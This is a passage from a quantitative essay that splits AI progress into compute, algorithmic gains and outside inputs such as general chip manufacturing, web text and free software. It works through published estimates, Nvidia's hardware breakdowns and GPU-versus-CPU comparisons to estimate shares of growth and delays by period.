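By the same numbers, leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year in total. With compute held fixed, better methods would have supplied about 0.3 of those units, or roughly 54%. Given the uncertainty in *k*, their contribution could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of the total. The two rates also come from slightly different sets of models, because Ho and colleagues left out models trained on other models' outputs when they estimated *b*.

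*The Price of Progress* uses the cost of running models to estimate how much progress came from algorithms. It uses open models, whose weights anyone can download, to control for the effect of competition on prices, and then divides out the fall in hardware prices. This leaves an improvement of about threefold a year from algorithms.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models released between 2023 and 2025 that the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This includes gains made after pretraining.

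A reader commenting under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong objects that a few wasteful models inflate this number. xAI's Grok 3, for example, is widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a huge amount of compute. The next developer to reach Grok 3's level with ordinary efficiency would appear to have made a great leap. The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure the best methods of each year, but the higher figure may still describe how fast followers catch up.

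The last column below shows what each rate would mean if compute grew fivefold a year. The column is an illustration, because the studies cover different years and *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not of training them.

| Source | What it covers | Algorithmic gain a year | Algorithms' share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition from 2012 | 2.5× | 36% |
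| Epoch AI | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 39% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running language models | 3× | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores up to 2025 | 6× | 53% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 63–72% |

The highest rate is 24 times the lowest, but the share only doubles. Even using MIRI's upper figure, compute would account for more than a quarter of the growth.

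### Methods that pay off at scale

All the rates in the table treat an algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute, but experiments suggest that many of the most important improvements don't work that way. In one experiment that Erdil and Besiroglu mention, Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a handwriting network from 1989 without using more compute or data, and its error rate fell by more than half. But a small version of a newer design, the Vision Transformer, performed badly when he tried it with the same compute.

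Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 2025. Most of the improvements they tried were equally useful at every size, but together gave less than a tenfold gain. Two others became more useful with scale, and accounted for 91% of the total gain when the researchers extrapolated to training runs of 2 × 10^23 operations.

One was the switch from the LSTM, a design that reads a passage one word at a time, to the Transformer, which processes all the words together. The other was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the old rule in 2020. In 2022, Google DeepMind replaced it with the rule behind its Chinchilla model. The new rule calls for smaller models and much more text.

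According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a Transformer trained with about 10^15 operations performed as well as an LSTM trained with 6 times the compute. At 10^17 operations, the LSTM needed 28 times the compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that it would need 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. The multiple roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

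This makes it hard to say how much of the gain comes from the algorithm. Suppose a laboratory moves from an LSTM trained with 10^15 operations to a Transformer trained with 10^17. The new model matches an LSTM trained with 2.8 × 10^18 operations, so effective compute has grown 2,800-fold. If the laboratory adds the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 100 and the Transformer a factor of 28, which is 42% of the growth on a log scale. If it changes the design first, the Transformer contributes only a factor of 6, or 23%. The Shapley method averages the Transformer's share over the two orders, which gives 32%.

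So even with logarithms, there is no single answer when an algorithm's benefit depends on scale. A laboratory that had stayed at 10^15 operations would have got only a sixfold gain from the Transformer, which became more valuable as cheaper compute let laboratories work at larger scales.

The two big changes also depended on inputs described in earlier sections. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that newer designs may scale well partly because they rely heavily on matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do best. The Chinchilla rule helps only developers who can find a lot more text. Studies count both changes as algorithmic progress, but AI research would have gained much less from them with slow chips and little text.

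Ho and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their formula keeps *k* the same over time, which means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

The distortion is smaller over short periods, because compute has less time to grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and concludes that scale-dependence has little effect on forecasts of AI speeding up its own development. The distortion is larger in the decade-long comparisons used to explain the rise of modern AI.

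### Kaplan's account from inside Anthropic

Outsiders have to guess the training compute of most leading models, so companies' own disclosures are valuable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been so fast in recent years that it was the main source of the growth in abilities. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

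"Dominated" suggests more than half, though it isn't a measured share. It fits reasonably well with the sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues. It is also compatible with the older finding that compute and data supplied most of the progress in language models, because that study ended in 2023 and covered only pretraining.

Some of Kaplan's evidence concerns what happens after pretraining. He used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled form of the single scale that Ho and colleagues developed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

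The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on practice tasks such as fixing bugs. This is good evidence that pretraining explains only part of a model's ability. It is weaker evidence that algorithms mattered more than compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Kaplan was also taking part in a policy debate. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, and Kaplan was arguing that loss was not enough.

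The choice of measure can change how fast progress appears to be, as well as what appears to have caused it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on computer code from the company's own files. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that the capabilities index did not speed up nearly as much. Measuring algorithmic progress by loss would therefore show a surge in 2026 that would mostly not appear in benchmarks.

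### Compute inside algorithmic progress

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories need it to test new methods, generate synthetic text and run reinforcement learning. Much of this compute is not counted in the total for a finished model's training run. A better method found through thousands of trial runs counts as algorithmic progress, even if the laboratory could not have found it without the chips.

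Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts this into a formula, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, ten times the research compute with the same labour would make software progress 2.8 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on them. The formula is still a useful warning against crediting the algorithms' share of progress to researchers alone.

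Studies also make the opposite error, counting some engineering work as compute. The forum essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that keeping faster chips busy takes constant effort. Suppose a laboratory uses 40% of its chips' top speed and then buys chips that are twice as fast. If its engineers rewrite the software to keep using 40%, the laboratory performs twice as many operations. Without their work, usage might have dropped to 20%, and the new chips would have added nothing. A study that counts operations would record a doubling of compute and no algorithmic progress.

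### Who paid, who wrote and who built

These studies count operations but don't record why the number rose. Compute rises fivefold whether a laboratory spends five times as much on chips or the price of computing falls by 80% on the same budget. The count also doesn't show whether gamers, phone buyers or AI companies paid for the improvements that made chips cheaper.

Data gets even less attention. Erdil and Besiroglu count the images used for training, which doesn't separate holiday photographs from the paid work of labelling them. Ho and colleagues have no separate term for data. If a developer trains on more text, the extra operations count as compute. If it finds better text, that raises *b* and counts as a better method, even when unpaid writers produced the text for other readers.

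The contribution of free software is also hidden, because no formula has a term for Linux or Python. Erdil and Besiroglu expect their estimate of algorithmic progress to include improvements to Nvidia's libraries for running calculations on GPUs. One of these, cuBLAS, handles matrix arithmetic for scientists and engineers in general, while another, cuDNN, is specifically for neural networks. The estimate combines improvements to both.

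The split between compute and algorithms therefore doesn't match the split between outside contributions and AI's own. The compute share partly reflects money that AI companies themselves spent on chips, and the algorithms' share includes text and tools borrowed from outside AI.

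## Estimating the outside share of growth

General hardware progress supplied an estimated 1% to 13% of the growth in effective compute since 2020, based on the original calculation below, which uses published growth rates. Before 2010, outside progress supplied nearly all the growth in training compute. The growth rates set limits on the share that came from text and free software, but no evidence yet supports a single figure.

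The calculation uses natural logarithms, written ln. Any other base would give the same shares.

### Step 1: Choose a period

The estimate depends on the period it covers because some inputs that began outside AI later became part of it, as Nvidia's chips did. The main calculation covers 2020 to 2026 because Epoch AI's figures for the training compute of leading language models start in 2020.

The starting date also determines what counts as growth. If AI developers already had full access to an input in 2020 and it hasn't improved since, it has grown by a factor of 1. Because ln 1 is zero, the input adds nothing to growth after 2020, even if no model could work without it.

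### Step 2: Split the growth in training compute

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in calculation per dollar:

5 / 3.5 = 1.43

ln 1.43 / ln 5 = 0.357 / 1.609 = 22%

Higher spending therefore accounts for 78% of the growth in compute, and cheaper calculation for the other 22%.

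The 22% figure is uncertain because it depends on the gap between two uncertain estimates, the growth in compute and the growth in spending. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth in compute is four- to sixfold a year. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year in either case, cheaper computation would account for 10% of the growth in compute at the low end and 30% at the high end.

Outsiders may also overestimate the compute used to train some recent models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said they generally do so for Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the newest models used a third of the compute that analysts assume, growth over six years would average 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. The 22% might not change much, because analysts often estimate cost from the same chips and hours, so cost estimates would probably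 fall too.

A direct measurement gives a similar answer. Epoch AI found that price-performance has improved 49% a year since 2023, which would account for 25% of fivefold growth, or 19–31% over the confidence interval. But it also found that price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips.

The direct figure also depends on who makes the chips. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI priced Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. The customer's price is the right one for measuring a spillover, because if Nvidia makes a chip twice as fast and doubles the price, the buyer gets no more performance per dollar.

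Longer training runs complicate the split. Epoch AI estimates that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If the cost of a run covers only the hours it uses the chips, as rent would, a longer run costs more, and the 3.5-fold growth in spending already includes the extra time. Fivefold growth then has three parts:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of compute growth |
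|---|---|---|
| More dollars' worth of chips in use | 2.5 | 57% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More calculation per dollar | 1.43 | 22% |

If the cost instead covered the chips' full purchase price, a longer run would get more work from them at no extra cost. Longer runs would then explain almost all of the 1.43, leaving price-performance improving by only 2% a year. That is hard to reconcile with the direct measurement, so the first reading is more likely right.

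Epoch AI also split the growth another way, using models released since 2018. It found that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. These account for about 27%, 41% and 33% of the growth, respectively. The 27% for faster chips isn't directly comparable to the 22% above, because it measures speed per chip, and faster chips usually cost more. The fraction of their chips' top speed that developers used may also have grown, by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had data on this.

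### Step 3: Split the gains in the chips

Some of the fall in the price of calculation comes from AI itself, because chip designers increasingly build for neural networks. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a rough breakdown of where the gains came from. His slides for *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) show that the top speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run a trained network rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion about ten years later. The chart in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds a newer chip that reaches 20,000 trillion.

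| Source of gain | 1,000-fold rise in ten years | Share | 5,000-fold rise in 12 years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chip | – | – | 2 | 8% |

The shares use logarithms, as before. The factors in the newer version multiply to 4,800 because Dally rounded them.

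Neural networks often work well with short number formats, which store each number in fewer bits and make multiplication much less work. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication uses about 15 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction and the numbers to use. For a single multiplication and addition, this takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. For one of the newer matrix instructions, which multiplies two small blocks of numbers at once, it takes only about a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic.

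Sparsity means skipping some of the weights in a network, usually after its developers have set them to zero. A better manufacturing process makes smaller transistors, the tiny switches that chips are made of. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, notes that Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one over the decade. (These names no longer refer to the size of any one part.)

Manufacturing is the strongest candidate for an outside input, because phone and computer buyers paid for much of it. Number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity mostly serve neural networks. Merritt reports Dally as saying that demand from large language models had been setting the pace for hardware companies. Even the 13% for manufacturing is not purely an outside input in recent years, because AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips.

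Dally leads Nvidia's research team, and other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips. He has no obvious reason to understate manufacturing's contribution, but his breakdown focuses mostly on the work Nvidia does itself.

His figures describe the top speed of one chip at running a trained network, which differs from training work per dollar in several ways:

- The 4,000 trillion assumes 8-bit numbers and sparsity. Without sparsity and with 16-bit numbers, which are common in training, the same chip reaches about 1,000 trillion. That is a 250-fold gain over the 2012 chip, and a 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing would be 17% of it.
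- Chips have become larger and more expensive. The newest one in Dally's chart joins two chips, each as large as a factory can make. It is 5,000 times as fast as the 2012 chip but only 1,250 times as energy-efficient, so it draws about four times as much power.
- Real programs rarely reach top speed, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another.

Epoch AI's measure of price-performance avoids part of the first problem by multiplying operations by the number of bits. If a chip does 16 times as many operations but on numbers a quarter as long, its score rises only fourfold. The same adjustment again reduces Dally's 1,000-fold gain to 250-fold, with 17% from manufacturing. Our World in Data measures speed with 32-bit numbers, so its series misses much of the gain from using shorter ones.

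The 13% may also understate what smaller transistors made possible. A blog article from SIGARCH, an association of computer architecture researchers, separates the gains from having more and better transistors from the gains from using them well. But designers could fit large matrix units onto a chip only because transistors had shrunk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the older manufacturing process would have allowed only half the gain from matrix instructions. Removing the newer process would then reduce the total gain by a factor of 5 (2.5 from the process itself and 2 from the halved matrix gain), or 23% of the 1,000-fold gain. The Shapley method averages this with the original 13%, which gives 18%. No published figure shows how large this effect was.

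### Step 4: Add the algorithmic gains

The calculation so far covers only compute. Effective compute also includes algorithmic progress, and the more useful recent estimates of that range from threefold a year (Epoch AI's central estimate) to sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues).

With threefold progress, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and with sixfold progress it grows 30-fold. If all the gains in price-performance came from outside AI, the outside share would be:

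ln 1.43 / ln 15 = 0.357 / 2.708 = 13%

ln 1.43 / ln 30 = 0.357 / 3.401 = 10%

If only manufacturing did, each figure would shrink to 13% of its size:

| What counts as outside | Share of compute growth | Share of all growth, algorithms 3× | Share of all growth, algorithms 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gains in price-performance | 22% | 13% | 10% |
| Manufacturing only | 3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

General hardware progress explains roughly 1–13% of the growth in effective compute since 2020. If manufacturing accounted for 23% of the chip gains instead of 13%, the low end of that range would rise only to between 2% and 3%.

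The outside share is probably in the lower half of the range, because AI customers paid for about as much of Nvidia's progress as gamers did in 2020–2022 and for nearly all of it afterwards. Suppose half of the design gains came from outside AI in the first three years and none in the next three, while all the manufacturing gains came from outside throughout. About 35% of the improvement in price-performance would then have come from outside AI, making the outside share about 4–5% of all growth. Price-performance also improved faster in the later years, which would lower the figure slightly.

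The outside share is even smaller under higher estimates of algorithmic progress. MIRI estimated progress of 16- to 60-fold a year for catching up with existing models. At that rate, even the entire improvement in price-performance would explain only 6–8% of the growth.

A separate judgement gives a similar result. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms, which leaves 20–40% for training compute and data. If that remainder were all compute, cheaper calculation would account for 22% of it, or 4–9% of total progress. The essay presents its 60–80% figure as a rough impression, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

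These figures separate the gains from compute and the gains from algorithms. But if laboratories could use scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer only because they had more compute, an analyst could reasonably credit the gains from those methods to compute.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the length of tasks that AI can complete, using a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, a slowdown in compute eventually slows algorithmic progress too, and the growth in both traces back to compute. Cheaper calculation would then account for 22% of all growth, the same as its share of compute growth.

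A less extreme version credits compute only with the gains that depend on scale. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, two such changes made up 91% of the total gain. If the same fraction applied to threefold algorithmic progress, the calculation would be:

credited to compute = 1.609 + 0.91 × 1.099 = 2.609, out of 2.708

outside share = 22% × 2.609 / 2.708 = 21%

Sixfold progress also gives 21%, so general hardware progress would explain about a fifth of the growth if every gain in price-performance counts as coming from outside AI, or about 3% if only manufacturing counts.

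This version has two weaknesses as a main estimate. Both of the changes behind the 91% had happened by 2022, so the figure may not apply to methods that laboratories have found since. This version also gives researchers no credit for inventing the methods. Splitting the scale-dependent gains equally between compute and research would put the outside share at 16–17%.

DeepSeek-V3 is partial evidence that progress doesn't simply follow compute. Epoch AI notes that the model's final training run took only 2.788 million GPU-hours, and that US export controls limited the company's access to the best chips. But that number leaves out the compute the developers used to find their methods.

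### Step 5: Set limits on text and tools

Web text and open-source software have no agreed weight in this calculation. They matter to nearly everything a language model does, but growth accounting requires estimates of how much their quality or quantity increased each year, and how much that improved the model.

More text already counts as compute. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, write the relationship as:

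training compute ∝ amount of data × size of model × number of passes over the data

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 3.15 × 10^23 operations at about six operations per weight per token. Training the same model on twice as much fresh text would have taken 6.3 × 10^23 operations. That increase already includes the extra text, so adding a separate doubling for the text would count it twice.

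An analyst could instead credit text with part of the growth in compute. Under the usual rule for large training runs, developers increase text and model size by the same factor. When compute grows fivefold, each grows by the square root of 5, or 2.24. Text would then account for half of the growth in compute, or 24–30% of the growth in effective compute.

The extra text, however, contributed nothing until a company paid for the chips to process it. Most of the text was already online, and the amount developers could afford to use grew. Crediting text with half of the growth would also mean subtracting that half from the shares credited to spending and cheaper chips. Giving text half the credit is a defensible way to describe how much the field relied on it, but that half can't simply be added to the figures in Step 4.

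Better text counts as algorithmic progress instead, and no study separates what outside writers contributed to it from what AI developers did.

General tools such as Linux and Python were already available in 2020, so only improvements since then can count toward the outside share of growth. Many of the improvements that mattered most to training were AI-specific. Dally's 2023 slides show that over two and a half years, software work at Nvidia, which sells to AI developers, made existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast on a set of standard training tests.

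Limits are safer than a guess here. At one extreme, better outside text and tools contributed nothing to growth after 2020, and the outside share stays at 1–13%. At the other, they supplied all of the algorithmic progress, and every gain in price-performance also came from outside. Spending would then be the only AI-specific contribution:

ln 3.5 / ln 15 = 46%

ln 3.5 / ln 30 = 37%

If spending keeps its full share, the outside share therefore can't exceed 54% with threefold algorithmic progress, or 63% with sixfold progress. The true figure must be far below these limits, because reaching them would mean AI researchers had contributed nothing to AI's algorithms.

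New evidence on how much algorithmic progress came from outside text or tools could narrow the range. Algorithms account for 41–53% of all growth, so each tenth of algorithmic progress traced to these sources would add 4 or 5 percentage points to the outside share. If the true fraction were a fifth, text and tools would add 8–11 points, more than the central estimate for hardware.

### Step 6: Repeat the calculation for earlier years

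*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems. Training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010. Over the same period, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two years. This is a common simplification of Moore's law, which strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip.

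In growth per year, those doubling times are factors of 1.48 and 1.41:

ln 1.41 / ln 1.48 = 0.347 / 0.390 = 89%

Over 58 years, the compute in a notable training run rose from about 3 × 10^4 operations to 2 × 10^14, a factor of nearly seven billion. Doubling every two years over that period gives a factor of 540 million, leaving only a factor of 12 for bigger budgets, longer runs and everything else.

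Nearly all of the hardware progress in those years came from outside AI. Companies improved processors for businesses, scientists and households, and AI researchers were a tiny part of the market. Designers had little reason to build chips around neural networks, so the gains don't need to be divided using Dally's method.

The trend is based on only 19 systems, and the uncertainty range for its doubling time is 17 to 29 months. If compute doubled every 17 months, cheaper computing explains 71% of the growth. If it doubled every 29 months, compute grew more slowly than its price fell, which would mean that researchers spent less on each run over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also finds that training compute before 2010 kept pace with price-performance. The doubling time of 1.8 months in one of its captions is a misprint.

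Douglas and Verstyuk reached a similar conclusion from US investment statistics. They found that the country's stock of computing power grew almost entirely because computing became cheaper, since investment grew much more slowly and old machines lost their value quickly. They assumed that AI used a constant fraction of this stock, but acknowledge that this assumption fits recent years badly. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

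The outside share of effective compute before 2010 is much harder to estimate, because the studies of algorithmic progress start in 2012. If algorithms didn't improve at all, the outside share was 89%. If they improved threefold a year, as they may have done since, it was 23%. Algorithms certainly did improve, but probably by less than threefold a year, since AI research went through several long slumps in that period. The share was therefore probably between 23% and 89%, but the data don't show where in that range it fell.

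The years from 2010 to 2020 fall between these two cases. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute in ordinary notable systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, or grew 4.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved about 1.35-fold a year. This improvement accounts for 21% of the growth in compute, and for 12–13% of the growth in effective compute, which also includes algorithms improving 2.5- to 2.8-fold a year.

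That leaves out the switch from ordinary processors to graphics cards, which most AI researchers made in this decade. The switch made the Lugano team's core arithmetic 40 times as fast, ignoring any difference in price. If it sped up training by as much for the same money, it contributed ln 40, or 3.69, of the decade's total growth in compute of 14.59 (in natural logs). That is another 25% of the growth in compute, or about 15% of the growth in effective compute. The whole outside share for the decade would then be about 27–28%, though a smaller speedup would reduce it.

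These numbers can change a lot depending on which systems are included. Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled only every 9.9 months in a separate group of very large models starting in late 2015. Falling prices would explain 36% of that growth. An earlier study by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, based on 15 systems, found a doubling every 3.4 months, which would lower the share to 12%. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed once training runs outgrew small clusters of graphics cards, but is not confident in that explanation.

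### The results by period

| Period | Growth in training compute per year | Outside share of compute growth | Outside share of effective-compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 1.48× | About 89% | 23–89% |
| 2010–2020 | 4.3× | 21%, or 46% with the switch to graphics cards | 12–28% |
| 2020–2026 | 5× | 3–22% | 1–13% |

All the figures cover hardware only. The first row assumes algorithms improved somewhere between not at all and threefold a year. The second counts all chip improvement as coming from outside AI, which overstates the outside share for the last few years of the decade, when Nvidia had begun adding matrix units for AI. The third row's figure would rise to about a fifth at most if algorithmic gains that depend on scale counted as compute.

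The outside share fell mainly because AI companies began to spend much more. Price-performance improved by roughly 35–50% a year in all three periods. This accounted for almost all the growth in the first period, but in the last, spending also more than tripled each year.

### Mistakes that change the answer most

The most serious mistake is to confuse something the field inherited once with something that grows every year. The switch to graphics cards gave researchers a one-time fortyfold gain, nearly all of it before 2020. Including that gain in the calculation for 2020–2026 would raise the upper estimate of the outside share from 13% to 36%, although nobody got the benefit a second time. The same mistake is easy to make with web text. GPT-3 would have been useless without the existing stock of text, but that doesn't show how fast the stock grew afterwards.

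Averaging over too long a period produces an error of similar size. Across all three periods, the outside share of compute growth since 1952 is about 60%. Most of that comes from the 58 years before 2010, when computing got steadily cheaper and AI budgets hardly grew. Applying the 60% to a model released in 2026 would overstate the outside share of recent compute growth by a factor of three or more.

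Counting every chip improvement as outside, rather than only manufacturing improvements, makes the recent share about seven times as large. This choice affects the recent hardware estimate more than any other. Treating the 22% share of compute growth as a share of all growth only about doubles the result. Better data on who paid for chip design would improve the hardware estimate more than a more precise rate of algorithmic progress would.

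A change in the share can also mislead, because it may have nothing to do with the outside input. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If run times had been constant since 2020, compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and cheaper calculation would have supplied 28% of that growth instead of 22%, even though chips would have improved at the same rate.

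## Estimating the delay without outside inputs

General hardware progress supplied perhaps 1–13% of AI's growth since 2020, but a missing input can delay a whole field even if its share of growth is small. Without gaming chips, AI researchers on a fixed budget would probably have waited about four to eight years for ordinary processors to match a 2008 gaming card. Published speed comparisons are consistent with a wait of anywhere from under 3 years to about 12. A rich company could have avoided much of the wait by buying more machines.

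### Inputs that cannot replace each other

Suppose a translation program needs a fast chip, a large stock of text and a learning method, and is useless if any one of them is missing. Removing any one input reduces its performance by 100%, so the three losses add up to 300%, which counts the same performance three times. The Shapley method would bring the total back to 100% by giving each input a third, but developers who lost the chip would still have no working program.

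The length of the delay would depend on how soon AI researchers found a substitute for the missing input. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes an extreme case. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but could not make its parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, when electronic parts could implement them.

### The delay formula

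Suppose a gaming card does *S* times as much work per dollar as the best alternative, and the alternative doubles its work per dollar every *T* years. After *t* years the alternative has improved by a factor of 2^(t/T). It catches up with the original card when that factor equals *S*, which gives:

delay = T × log₂ S

The logarithm counts the doublings needed. An eightfold gap takes three doublings, or six years if each takes two. The two best-known measurements of the GTX 280 card give very different answers:

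2 × log₂ 70 = 12.3 years

2 × log₂ 2.5 = 2.6 years

The 70-fold speed-up comes from the largest network in the Stanford experiments of 2009, and the 2.5-fold figure comes from a study by Intel researchers a year later. The first speed-up is 28 times the second, but it implies a delay less than five times as long.

The formula gives the time needed to match one particular card. If cards kept improving faster than ordinary processors, as Steinkraus and colleagues observed in 2005, the lag would have grown with each generation.

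The length of the delay depends as much on how quickly processors were improving as on the size of the speed-up. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports from US government statistics that processor performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 (doubling every 1.8 years), but less than 10% a year since 2008 (doubling in more than seven years). At 10% a year, a 70-fold gap would take 45 years to close and a 2.5-fold gap nearly 10. These delays may be too long, because the statistics cover processors in general and matrix multiplication gains more from additional cores than most programs do. The Lugano team's estimate of progress is much faster and implies a doubling every 1 to 1.5 years, which is why its 40-fold speed-up gave a delay of only five to eight years.

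### Intel's test of the same card

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, compared a GTX 280 with Intel's four-core Core i7-960 processor. All twelve researchers worked at Intel, which had a stake in the result. They chose 14 tasks that involve many independent calculations, such as multiplying matrices, sorting, filtering images and detecting collisions between objects in a game. They used well-tuned software on both chips, which on the Intel processor meant dividing the work among all four cores and using instructions that handle four numbers at once.

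The card was 2.5 times as fast as the processor on average. It did best at detecting collisions, where it was about 15 times as fast because it could use circuits built for drawing textures. Sorting and one physics calculation ran faster on the processor.

The result for matrix multiplication is more relevant to neural networks than the average is. The card performed 364 billion operations a second and the processor 94 billion, a 3.9-fold gap that implies a delay of 3.9 years. Even according to their specifications, the card could do only about nine times as much arithmetic per second as the processor.

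The 70-fold speedup that Raina and colleagues measured at Stanford may partly reflect their older processor, which had two cores instead of four, but their timings suggest that the processor also slowed disproportionately on large networks. They timed one network with 4.2 million weights and another with 45 million, nearly 11 times as many. The card took 9 times as long on the larger network, while the processor took 42 times as long. If the processor's time had grown in proportion to the number of weights, the card would have been about 19 times as fast on the larger network, and the delay would have been 8.4 years instead of 12.3. Much of the 70-fold gap therefore came from this disproportionate slowdown, some of which better software might have fixed.

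### Replies to the Intel study

Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues point out in *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms* that the card went on sale in June 2008 and the processor in October 2009. Correcting for the difference adds 16 months to the delay, which becomes 4.0 years for the average result and 5.2 years for matrix multiplication. Nvidia spokesman Andy Keane made a similar complaint, according to TechSpot, saying that Intel had tested a last-generation card.

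Anderson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also defend the claims of 10- to 100-fold gains. Programmers usually start with old code that runs on one core, redesign it for a graphics card and report the whole improvement. In a speech-recognition project they describe, careful programming made the old code 3.4 times as fast on a four-core processor and 10.5 times as fast on a GTX 280. The user of the old program did get a 10.5-fold gain, but the card was only 3.1 times as fast as the processor running tuned code.

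Researchers without graphics cards would have had a strong reason to write and use libraries tuned in this way, because they would have had no faster chip to turn to. Keane argued that such tuning "remains in the realm of experts", in a reply that appears in HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*. HotHardware objects that programming a graphics card well is also hard, and that Intel had never called either job easy. For neural networks, the experts' work was easy to share, because one good matrix library can speed up everyone's programs.

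Other critics thought the study overstated the card's advantage because it left out the time spent copying data to and from the card. Gregg and Hazelwood, in *Where is the Data?*, found that copying could make a job take 2 to 50 times as long as the card's calculation alone. Copying slows training less than most jobs because the weights stay on the card, and the Stanford timings already included it. *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, from Georgia Tech, reports that two four-core processors roughly matched one or two graphics chips on three scientific calculations. But those calculations use memory irregularly, which suits a card less well than multiplying large matrices does.

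None of these comparisons includes price, which is an input to the delay formula. The blogger mrb notes in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that a newer AMD gaming card cost about $390 and the Intel processor $570. The card's theoretical speed was 4.37 times that of the GTX 280. If its real speed was higher by the same factor, it would have been 10.9 times as fast as the processor and done 16 times as much work per dollar. That assumption is very uncertain, and the calculation also ignores the cost of the computer that holds the card.

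| Comparison | Speed-up | Delay if processors double every 2 years | Delay at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, largest network | 70 | 12.3 years | 45 years |
| mrb, per dollar | 16 | 8.0 years | 29 years |
| Stanford, smallest network | 12.9 | 7.4 years | 27 years |
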